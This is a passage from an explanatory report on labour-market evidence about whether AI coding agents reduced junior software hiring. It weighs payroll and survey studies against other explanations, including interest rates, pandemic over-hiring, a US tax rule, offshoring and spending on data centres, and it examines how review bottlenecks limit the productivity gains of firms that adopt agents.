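Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age and every level of exposure to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) calls this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, which is hardest on people who do not yet have a job. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. If employers had been dismissing many juniors because AI could do their work, separations should have fallen less in the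 most exposed occupations. The difference between the two groups came from hiring, where a gap opened after 2022.

So the missing jobs are mostly due to reduced hiring. Dismissals may still have risen, because separations also include resignations, and a larger fall in resignations could have offset the increase. Hyman and colleagues found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

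A household survey that distinguishes the routes into and out of work gives similar results. Atkinson and Yamco's *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used the Current Population Survey to follow 20- to 24-year-olds. It found no increase in the number of young people going from exposed jobs into unemployment. Unemployed young people were finding work in exposed occupations about as often as other groups were finding work. The change was among young people entering the labour force, typically from education, whose rate of going straight into an exposed job had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023.

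Atkinson and Yamco also worked out the most this could have added to national unemployment. Young people's employment in the most exposed third of occupations slipped from 16.4 to 15.5 percent between November 2022 and September 2025. Workers of that age are about 9 percent of the labour force, so if everyone affected had become unemployed, the effect would be

0.9 points × 0.09 ≈ 0.08 points

or about a tenth of a percentage point after rounding. That is an upper limit for these workers, since some will have taken other jobs or stayed in education. It covers all exposed occupations, of which software is only one.

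### Occupations where AI replaces tasks

An exposure score does not show whether a tool does a junior worker's job or helps the junior do it, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic reports what people use its Claude models for. Claude sorts the conversations. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task or keeps returning with error messages until the task is done, and as complementary use if the user is learning something, refining a draft with Claude, or asking it to check finished work.

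For each occupation, the economists measured automation, complementary use and total use, and estimated how each was related to employment growth while holding the other two constant. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard-deviation increase in automation. The difference was 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Complementary use was not significantly related to young workers' employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth about 2 points higher. When the economists used later releases of the index, the estimate for automation among the youngest workers fell to about 8 points.

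Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the gap. There is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates would hurt young people more in jobs where Claude's users delegate tasks to it than in jobs where they collaborate with it. The economists suggest that AI is best at codified knowledge, the kind that people learn from textbooks and manuals, and worst at what they pick up through years of practice. New graduates have much more of the first kind than the second. When the economists scored occupations on both, they found that young people's employment had grown more slowly in those that rely heavily on codified knowledge, but the relationship was no longer significant once they accounted for education.

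The index is a rough guide to what employers do, because it covers one company's models and records how people interact with Claude rather than whether firms have reorganised their work. The two are especially easy to confuse in programming. If a developer pastes in a broken script and comes back with the next error, the index counts this as automation, even though the developer is still working and still responsible for the result.

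### The pandemic and education

The estimates below compare young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Employers included | What the estimate allows for | Change in most exposed fifth relative to least, points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the data since 2018 | Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
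| In the data since 2018 | Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| In the data since 2018 | Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| In the data since 2018 | Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| In the data since 2018 | All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |
| In the data since 2021 | Nothing | −19.3 | −25.8 to −12.8 |
| In the data since 2021 | Share of graduates | −5.9 | −20.6 to +8.8 |

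One objection is that employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young people in exposed occupations, many of whom could work from home, rose relative to that of young people in the least exposed occupations. By mid-2020 this relative employment was about 13 points above its level in 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom, and that this reversal was complete by November 2022. If the end of the boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for another 17 points.

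That is a good answer to the claim that the gap is merely a return to normal, but it is weaker evidence that something new began with ChatGPT. On average, young people in exposed occupations fell behind no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. They fell 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, a little over 5 points a year, and another 17 points by June 2026, a little under 5 points a year.

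The most damaging objection concerns education. When the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate fell by half, from 17.9 to 9.1 points, and its confidence interval then included zero. In the sample that starts in 2021, the estimate fell by more than two thirds. Something other than AI may have hurt the job prospects of recent graduates in general. One possibility is that employers found them less well prepared because the pandemic had disrupted their schooling.

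Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect from the estimate, because if AI replaces textbook knowledge, it will hurt occupations with many graduates. They therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as the two ends of a range. The data can hardly separate AI's effect from education's, because exposure and education overlap so much. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so no one can compare highly exposed graduate jobs with graduate jobs that AI barely affects.

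In occupations where over 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, and by similar amounts regardless of exposure to AI. The contrast is clearer in occupations with few graduates, where exposed jobs have declined while unexposed ones have grown. Software development is a graduate occupation, so the study's most relevant findings for it are those where AI exposure explains the least.

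Young people without degrees have struggled too. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young workers with and without a college education, and suggests that AI is therefore not the main cause. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that young adults' employment rates have lagged behind those of other workers at every level of education. A poor job market for young people in general cannot by itself explain why occupations exposed to AI did worse than others, but it means a graduate's failure to find a programming job is weak evidence about AI.

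### Interest rates and birthdays

The most detailed critique is *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, which has an obvious interest in the answer. They argue that the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. Almost half of the fall in employment among young developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI did not release a version with data protection for companies until that August. Vacancies in occupations exposed to AI had been falling since the spring of 2022, when the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, and the economists think higher rates are the more likely cause.

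Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that interest rates affect employment in general, but they do not think rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The revised paper adds that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also leaves the estimate almost unchanged, at 17.8 points. But the sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries such as construction, so the test may miss how expensive borrowing affected software companies in 2022.

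The Stanford lab now largely agrees with the critics about the early months. It explains on its dashboard that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier declines probably had other causes. That would fit the history of the tools better, since those of early 2023 could do little without close supervision. The 19 percent figure counts from November 2022, so not all of it should be attributed to AI.

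Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that a hiring freeze applied equally to all ages would look as if it targeted young workers. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 22-to-25 age band shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds leave it and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older band stays level, because people move into it from below as others move out.

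The same arithmetic can produce a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs. Suppose two occupations each have 400 workers aged 22 to 25, and 100 of them turn 26 each year and leave the age group. In the first occupation, which requires a degree, all 100 replacements are new hires. In the second, 60 are people already in the job who turn 22, and only 40 are new hires. If both occupations halve their hiring, the first loses 50 young workers and the second loses 20. The first then appears to have cut back more on young workers, although both reduced hiring by the same proportion.

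Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the rate at which workers age out of the band has not changed much. This does not answer the objection, which holds even at a steady rate if hiring falls. Their other two replies are better. They find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that do not require a degree, where exposed and unexposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new recruits. They also say that employers in their sample have cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than ageing can explain. Ageing out probably makes the gap look larger than it is, but does not create all of it.

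### Payroll records and national surveys

The employers in the payroll data are larger than average, and the main sample includes only those that stayed in the records throughout, so it leaves out companies that closed or started up during the period. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, twice the national rate. If young developers have moved from large companies to start-ups, the study would count their departures but not their new jobs.

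Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it fell by 2.2 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.1. Restricting the survey to the kind of full-time employees who appear in the payroll data did not narrow the gap. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights responses to reflect immigration. Without weights, the survey shows a fall of 4.7 points, about a third of the payroll figure.

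The two sources give similar results for the industries where software workers are most common. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was 23.1 points in the ADP payroll data and 21.3 in the survey, though the survey's interval runs from about 7 to 35. The sources differ most on education, health care and public administration, where young people's exposed jobs grew faster than unexposed ones in the survey but slightly more slowly in the payroll data. So the 19 percent figure is probably too high for the American economy as a whole, but the survey gives no reason to think the payroll data exaggerate the gap in the industries closest to software.

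About 30 percent of the payroll records lack a job title, which adds some further uncertainty. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth is 12 percent below its November 2022 level when the researchers fill the gaps from workers' own histories and 8 percent below when they don't, so a third of the decline depends on this step.

### Junior hiring in other studies and countries

Government records confirm that young people's employment fell in exposed industries. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within each state using records that link American workers to their employers. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industries, after statistical adjustment, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. It stayed level in less exposed industries.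 The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is a share of a smaller workforce. An employer that once hired 40 young people a year with 100 on staff, and now hires 35 with 88 on staff, has about the same hiring rate but hires five fewer people.

Tucker's records cover far more employers than ADP's, but they do not include occupations, so they count a software company's receptionists along with its programmers. Tucker also found some signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, and estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline by mid-2025. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which Tucker reads as consistent with an effect of AI. But hardly any employer could have handed work to the chatbot within weeks, so an immediate effect would have to come mostly from employers' expectations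 about AI.

None of this evidence shows which employers use AI. ADP removes employers' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states. They found the sharpest declines where people use Claude most. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger came closer to identifying employers that use AI, using American résumés and job advertisements. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), they found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, and employers' advertisements for juniors increasingly left out tasks that AI can do.

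That is the pattern one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ in other ways, as the buyers of Copilot did. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young Danes' employment in exposed occupations, the Stanford lab reports, but it was no worse at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI than at firms that did not. That would be hard to explain if adopting the tools made employers stop hiring juniors. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than giving their tasks to an agent, though, so the two studies may not be measuring the same thing.

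Remote work is another possible cause, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that it explained the fall in juniors' share of hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data and found instead that AI exposure remained important while remote work did not. Economists at the New York Fed, whom Axios quoted, think remote work has "meaningfully contributed" to young graduates' difficulties.

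Young Canadians are also struggling to get hired, while layoffs in Canada have stayed relatively low. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards' *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than to people losing jobs. That figure covers all young people, so it cannot show whether those in AI-exposed occupations fared worse. AI might be expected to reduce junior hiring without increasing departures, but an ordinary hiring slump can do the same.

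## Timing and other causes of the hiring slump

US software job postings began to fall in early 2022, about three years before coding agents came into wide use. Agents therefore cannot have started the slump, although they may have prolonged or deepened it. Several other changes affected software employers around the time it began, and each could explain part of the fall.

### Two timelines

The job website Indeed publishes a daily index of the job postings on its site, adjusted for seasonal patterns and set to 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic. Postings for software developers peaked in late February 2022, according to the FRED Blog's *Was there a tech-hiring bubble?*. In *Good Night, and Good Luck*, the programming blogger Pallás (2026) calculated from Indeed's data that they peaked at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level and had fallen 39 percent from that peak by the time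 OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the later figures in the table below come from *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic database.

Our World in Data dates the first mainstream coding assistants to 2021, when GitHub previewed Copilot. GitHub put Copilot on general sale in 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025. That summer, about 31 percent of developers used agents at least once a month, according to a survey of 49,000 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers (Tech Brew, 2025). By April 2026, the share using agents had risen to 59 percent, and the share using them daily at work had risen from 14 to 37 percent, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

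Agents often sign the code they write, while an assistant's suggestions usually leave no trace. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub for these signatures and estimated that 22 to 29 percent had adopted agents by 21 February 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites GitHub's own figures, in which agents were involved in one in three pull requests (changes that programmers submit for review) in October 2026, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier.

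| Date | AI coding tools | US software postings (February 2020 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Copilot in preview | About 230, the peak |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT released | About 140 |
| February 2025 | Claude Code launched | 66 early in the month |
| Spring and summer 2025 | 31% of developers use agents monthly, 14% daily | About 63 at the end of April |
| December 2025 | | 67 |
| February 2026 | Agents in 22–29% of GitHub projects | 71 |
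| April 2026 | 59% of developers use agents, 37% daily | 72 |
| June 2026 | | About 73 |
| October 2026 | Agents involved in a third of pull requests | 28% above May 2025 |

Pallás calculates that 53 percent of the total fall in software postings came before ChatGPT's release. *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025), by Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, puts the share at nearly half for a wider group of technology jobs. Coding assistants are not a plausible cause of this early fall either, because GitHub began selling a version of Copilot for organisations only after ChatGPT's release.

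In July 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab reported that software postings had risen almost 15 percent since Claude Code's launch, while postings of all kinds had fallen 7 percent. But the size of the recovery depends on the starting date, because software postings dipped in the spring of 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that they grew by only 0.8 percent in the year to 23 January 2026. From January 2025 to June 2026 they rose about 7 percent, and nearly all of that rise came in 2026. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall had returned to theirs.

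More postings do not necessarily mean more hiring. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, found that engineering vacancies at technology companies had risen 44 percent since January 2024, while hiring of engineers had fallen 17 percent. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to find. Some postings may be for jobs that employers don't intend to fill. Pallás notes that Greenhouse, a recruiting software company, estimated that 18 to 22 percent of the postings on its platform were for such jobs. The hiring data end in April 2026, too early to capture much hiring from that year's new postings. They also cover only the United States, while the vacancy data are global.

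The recovery may already be weakening at technology companies, where engineering vacancies grew 2.5 percent over the past year and were lower in November 2026 than in March. Indeed's index also includes banks, hospitals and other employers, so it can differ from the technology-company figures without either being wrong.

### What an effect of agents would look like

If agents are reducing hiring, the decline should start or steepen in 2025, be largest at employers that can hand over the most work to agents, and grow as those employers use agents more. Employers that use only assistants would be a useful comparison, because without them a study could mistake a delayed effect of these older tools for an effect of agents.

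National postings show no such downturn. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the ratio of technology postings to postings for jobs that AI can do little of, such as nursing and food service, was fairly steady from late 2023 to mid-2025, apart from a slight slip in early 2025. After that, software postings rose while total postings fell. This is evidence against a large effect of agents on total demand for developers. It does not rule out a smaller one, because postings might have recovered faster without agents. Indeed's economists had already suggested that AI could be preventing a rebound even if it had not caused the original fall.

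At least one study does report a separate effect. Borri and colleagues found that job advertisements grew more slowly at companies more exposed to agents after Claude Code 2.0 came out in September 2025. This is compatible with the national recovery. If postings grew by 15 percent at less exposed companies and by 10 percent at more exposed ones, the total would rise despite the 5-point shortfall. As in the Copilot study, though, the less exposed companies may have hired people the others turned away.

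Indeed Hiring Lab found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but have generally recovered the most since May 2025. Indeed's economists think AI may have begun to create more jobs than it destroys. A simpler possibility is that the occupations whose postings fell furthest had the most room to recover. Indeed's scores also measure exposure to generative AI in general rather than to agents.

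### Pandemic over-hiring

During the pandemic, people shopped, worked and entertained themselves online, and companies hired developers to meet the demand. When demand eased, companies had more developers than they needed, so they could stop advertising developer jobs for years without laying anyone off.

Suppose a company needs 100 developers but has 130, and a tenth of them leave each year. If it hires nobody, it has 117 after one year, 105 after two and 95 after three. So it advertises no jobs for more than two years, then starts again. If fewer people resign because jobs are scarce, the surplus lasts longer.

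The over-hiring explanation predicts that the occupations with the biggest booms will have the biggest slumps, and that hiring will return to normal once the surplus is gone. The first prediction is broadly right for software, which had the largest boom and the largest fall in postings, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). Pallás points out that postings fell about 70 percent from their peak, while employment in computer systems design fell only 5 percent between March 2023 and September 2026. Over-hiring would also explain this difference.

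Banking had a hiring boom almost as large as software's, but in February 2025 its postings were only 7 percent below their pre-pandemic level, compared with about 35 percent for software. The size of the boom therefore cannot fully explain software's slump. A surplus of staff from 2022 should also have mostly disappeared by now. In late 2025, Laura Ullrich of Indeed still blamed weak technology hiring partly on post-pandemic overstaffing, CIO Dive reported, but that explanation becomes less convincing with each year of low hiring.

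### Higher interest rates

Companies pay developers before the software they write earns anything. A project that costs $1 million and brings in $1.2 million five years later is worth doing if interest rates are close to zero. But if safe investments pay 5 percent, the company could turn that $1 million into about $1.28 million over the same period without hiring anyone. Higher rates also make investors less willing to fund start-ups, many of which spend most of their money on staff.

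The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates on 16 March 2022, about two weeks after software job postings peaked, and took them from 0.08 to 5.33 percent in about a year and a half. The European Central Bank raised its deposit rate from −0.5 to 4 percent, so higher rates could also explain why technology hiring fell in several European countries.

If money became tight everywhere, other hiring should have been weaker where technology hiring fell more. Indeed Hiring Lab found this pattern across American cities. Between early 2020 and early 2025, technology postings fell 28 percent in Austin, where other postings rose 11 percent, and 51 percent in Boston, where other postings fell 8 percent. This suggests that general economic conditions mattered, but the technology slump could also have reduced other hiring, since restaurants and shops do less business when local technology companies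 stop hiring.

Interest rates explain the start of the slump better than the recovery. Indeed Hiring Lab noted that by mid-2026 investors had largely given up hope of further rate cuts that year. Software postings had nevertheless been rising for months. Earlier cuts may have had a delayed effect, but they should have helped other employers too, and total postings were lower than a year before. In the Stanford payroll study, adjusting for each occupation's past sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap among young workers.

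Employers may find it hard to separate the effect of financial conditions from that of AI. Nicholas Bergson-Shilcock, who runs the Recurse Center, a programming retreat and recruiting business, told Lee for *New evidence strongly suggests AI is killing jobs for young programmers* (2025) that higher interest rates had caused the initial slump. By late 2024, he thought AI was partly responsible for the continuing weakness, because start-ups that might once have hired three to five people were hiring one or two and expecting more from them. But a start-up with less venture capital might do the same without AI.

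### The tax rule on software development

Until 2022, an American company could deduct its developers' salaries from its taxable income in the year it paid them. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years, starting halfway through the first tax year, so it could deduct only a tenth of the cost in that year.

For example, a company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, leaving a taxable profit of $900,000. At the federal rate of 21 percent, it would owe $189,000 and have no cash left to pay it. If its spending stayed the same, deductions for earlier years' spending would add up, and by the sixth year it would again deduct $1 million a year. So the rule hurt most at first, and it hurt growing companies and those with little cash more than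 others.

Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. The dates of the tax changes fit both the slump and the recovery quite well, but the rule applied only to companies that pay US tax. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) found that technology postings had fallen by similar amounts in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Canada since February 2020. American multinationals employ developers in all of these countries, but their response to the rule is unlikely to explain why postings fell about as much abroad as in the United States.

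The recovery also extends beyond America. Software's share of all postings has been rising in most of the large rich economies that Indeed tracks, except Germany and France. The tax rule probably made the American slump worse, especially for start-ups, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Pallás looked for a serious study of its effect on hiring and found none.

### Offshoring

Employers whose developers work from home may decide to hire in other countries, where salaries are lower. If this caused the American slump, the jobs no longer advertised in the United States should have appeared in countries such as India and Mexico.

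There is some sign of this in the totals. Eight emerging economies tracked by Indeed accounted for about 16 percent of technology postings in early 2020 and 28 percent by mid-2025. But that share can rise simply because postings elsewhere collapse. Indeed's figures allow a rough calculation for the 27 countries in its comparison, starting from 100 postings in February 2020:

| | February 2020 | October 2025 | Change |
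|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging economies | 16 | 23.5 | +7.5 |
| Advanced economies | 84 | 58.5 | −25.5 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | −18 |

Offshoring would explain less than a third of the rich countries' losses even if every additional posting in the emerging economies had moved there from a rich country. The share could be higher only if postings in the emerging economies would otherwise have fallen, or if companies moved work abroad without advertising the jobs on Indeed.

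The job titles that declined don't fit offshoring well either. Those that fell most in the United States, such as web developer, were also weak in the emerging economies, while machine learning engineers did relatively well in both. Indeed's economists conclude that offshoring played a subtle role at most. More recent Indian figures support that conclusion. According to IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026), postings rose in nearly 80 percent of Indian occupations in the three months to July 2026, but technology hiring weakened.

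### Money diverted to AI infrastructure

AI can lead to job losses among developers without writing any code, if employers cut payroll to pay for chips and data centres. The four big American cloud companies plan to spend around $733 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *State of AI Report* figures cited by Pallás. Investors who worry about such spending may press managers to cut other costs.

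Spending on AI data centres came too late to explain the 2022 decline. If it were the cause, cuts would also be concentrated at the companies building the data centres and would affect salespeople and recruiters as well as programmers. That may be true of some large technology companies, whose explanations for layoffs are hard to verify. But this spending doesn't explain weak hiring at banks and insurers well, because they don't build data centres on that scale. Crane and Soto also found that coder employment slowed in industries with few coders, as it did elsewhere.

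Dismissing developers would also pay for little of the investment. If the four companies dismissed 100,000 developers who cost $300,000 a year each, they would save $30 billion, about 4 percent of the planned spending. The saving could still help a company protect this year's profit, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over many years but count most salaries much sooner.

The same spending creates jobs, but mostly for people outside software. In its review of the job market for June 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that postings linked to data-centre construction were rising sharply and that employers wanted installation and maintenance workers with electrical skills.

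### What these causes leave unexplained

Over-hiring and higher interest rates together explain the collapse in software hiring in 2022 and 2023 well, but they explain much less well which developers employers still want. At the end of 2025, technology postings that mentioned AI were about 45 percent above their February 2020 level, while all technology postings were 34 percent below it, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Some of that difference may be a change in wording, as employers add AI to the descriptions of ordinary programming jobs. By April 2026, more than 47 percent of software postings mentioned AI, Fortune (2026) reported. But 37 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026 came from jobs with AI in the title, which suggests that employers' needs have changed too.

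The gap between beginners and experienced developers is harder to explain. In July 2025, American postings for senior and managerial technology jobs were 19 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for standard and junior jobs were 34 percent below, according to Indeed's *2025 Tech Talent Report*. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings over the year to May 2026.

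The tax rule gave employers no reason to prefer senior developers. It delayed the deduction on every dollar of salary, so the higher a developer's salary, the more it added to the cost of employing them. A company that needs cash for data centres would also save more by dismissing a senior developer than a junior one. Offshoring could hurt beginners more if companies send routine work abroad and keep design work at home, but it is unlikely to be the main reason because demand for the same job titles is also weak in emerging economies.

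Over-hiring and high interest rates can explain some of the age gap. A hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group fastest, as Iscenko and Curto Millet pointed out. High rates also discourage companies from training beginners, who cost money at first and become more productive later. Under both explanations, young developers' prospects should improve as hiring recovers. Software postings have been rising since the spring of 2025, yet in October 2026 the Stanford lab's payroll series still showed large declines in employment among the youngest developers and growth among older developers.

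## What happens at firms that adopt coding agents

Companies that adopt coding agents write much more code but finish only a little more work, and researchers have not detected a fall in their employment. The most detailed evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), in which two Harvard economists compared companies that adopted the tools at different times. These companies face much the same interest rates and tax rules, so comparing them excludes some influences that national figures combine with the effect of the agents. But the estimate for engineers is so imprecise that adopters could have lost a tenth of their engineering jobs without the study detecting it.

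### Comparing early and late adopters

The economists Chen and Stratton used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software that managers use to track their engineering teams. The records cover the code engineers submit, the tasks they complete, their meetings, and their use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. This let the economists see when each firm adopted an AI tool and follow its work from the first draft of code to the finished software. They estimated the effects of assistants and agents separately.

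The method is a staggered difference-in-differences comparison. Firms adopt the tool at different times, and those that have not yet adopted it serve as the comparison group. In the invented example below, firm A adopts an agent at the start of year 2, firm B adopts one at the start of year 3, and firm C never adopts one. The figures are pull requests per engineer per month.

| Firm | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
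|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| C | 12 | 13 | 14 |

In year 2, A's figure rises by 2. B and C have no agent yet, and their figures each rise by 1, so the estimated effect of A's first year with an agent is 2 − 1 = 1. In year 3, B's first year with an agent, B's figure rises by 2 and C's by 1, so the estimated first-year effect is again 1. Over both years, A's figure rises by 5 and C's by 2, so the estimated effect after two years is 5 − 2 = 3. A real study averages many such comparisons.

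A should not serve as a comparison for B in year 3, because A already has an agent and its engineers are still getting better at using it. A's figure rises by 3 that year, so comparing B with A would give 2 − 3 = −1, and the agent would appear to have made B's engineers less productive. Economists now have estimators that avoid this mistake, and Raymond and Dillon used one in their Copilot study.

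The estimates are valid only if early adopters would have followed the same path without the agents as firms that adopted later or not at all. Before a firm buys an AI tool, it usually has to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a small trial. Chen and Stratton argue that the time this takes has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The method also assumes that an agent has no effect on a firm before the recorded adoption date, and that one firm's adoption does not affect the others.

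### From more code to finished work

Chen and Stratton counted lines of code, commits (small changes that programmers save as they work) and pull requests. To measure finished work, they used records from Jira, a program where teams list their tasks. A task, or "issue", counts as resolved once the code is in use. An "epic" is a whole project or feature.

| Measure | Change after adopting assistants | Change after adopting agents |
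|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Resolved issues and epics | Small increase, not significant | Small increase, not significant |

In the August 2026 version of the study, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent in finished work from using agents. Teams might have been taking on bigger tasks, which would hide an increase in output, so they used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. They found no change in the average predicted time.

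The November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper suggests that finished work has begun to rise. Woodruff (2026) summarises it in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The revision covers 655 firms up to August 2026 and finds that after a firm adopts agents, lines of code rise by 44 percent, pull requests by 35.7 percent and resolved issues by 13.7 percent. Chen and Stratton call the result for resolved issues borderline, but the August version had ruled out an increase that large.

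The five extra months may explain the difference, because companies used agents far less in most of the earlier period. Borri and colleagues report figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models. Agents accounted for 8.5 percent of the text that models processed there in September 2025, 50.6 percent in March 2026 and 70.8 percent in August. If the new estimates are right, the pass-through from code to finished work is

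13.7 / 44 ≈ 0.31

so finished work grew a little under a third as much as the code did.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a similar drop-off among individual programmers. Among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits by 180 percent, but projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. A later version covering more than 500,000 developers reports increases of 240, 80 and 30 percent, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI. Chen and Stratton found much smaller gains in code, partly because they averaged over everyone at a firm, including engineers who seldom use the tools.

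An agent may write more lines than a person would for the same task, so more code does not necessarily mean faster work. In early 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

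The tools have improved a lot since then. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The developers' mistaken beliefs in the original trial also matter for employment, because managers who rely on their engineers' impressions may cut hiring in response to a gain that does not exist.

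### The code review bottleneck

In most companies, another engineer has to read a pull request before the code goes into use. The reviewer can approve it, ask questions or send it back for changes. Agents have made writing code much faster, but people still do most of the reviewing, so the code has to wait for them.

Pipeline Mag gives the August version's figures for what happened after firms adopted agents. Average review time rose by 49 percent and comments per pull request by 35 percent. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13 to 25 percent, although pull requests had not become significantly longer. A firm that used to produce 100 pull requests would now produce 123:

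- Accepted without changes before: 100 × 0.87 = 87
- Accepted without changes after: 123 × 0.75 ≈ 92

A 23 percent increase in pull requests yields only about 6 percent more that need no changes. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, the number that reviewers send back rises from 13 to about 31. This estimate is rough because it combines separate averages, but it helps explain why a large increase in code leads to a small increase in finished work.

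Chen and Stratton's model allows AI to change the quality of code as well as the quantity. Reviewers may be asking for more changes because drafts are worse or because rules are stricter. One junior engineer told the economists that, after AI-generated code caused outages, the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve it. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the junior engineer's project, and that person could look at the junior's work only about once a week.

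Companies have moved effort from writing code to reviewing it. In the November version of their paper, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent, according to Woodruff. If engineers had been spending about two thirds of their time on coding and a third on review, these changes would cancel out and firms would need as many engineers as before.

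New hires cannot easily relieve the bottleneck, because people who already know the code do 82.8 percent of the reviews. AI reviewers have not relieved it much either. Nearly 80 percent of the firms had used AI reviewers by March 2026, but these tools wrote only 23.3 percent of review comments, according to Pipeline Mag. Human reviewers seem to be catching many of the extra faults, since Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. However, Woodruff points out that bug report counts do not measure serious failures.

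Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers who worked on 103 code repositories. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents came into use. But the same changes occurred among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so agents were probably not the cause.

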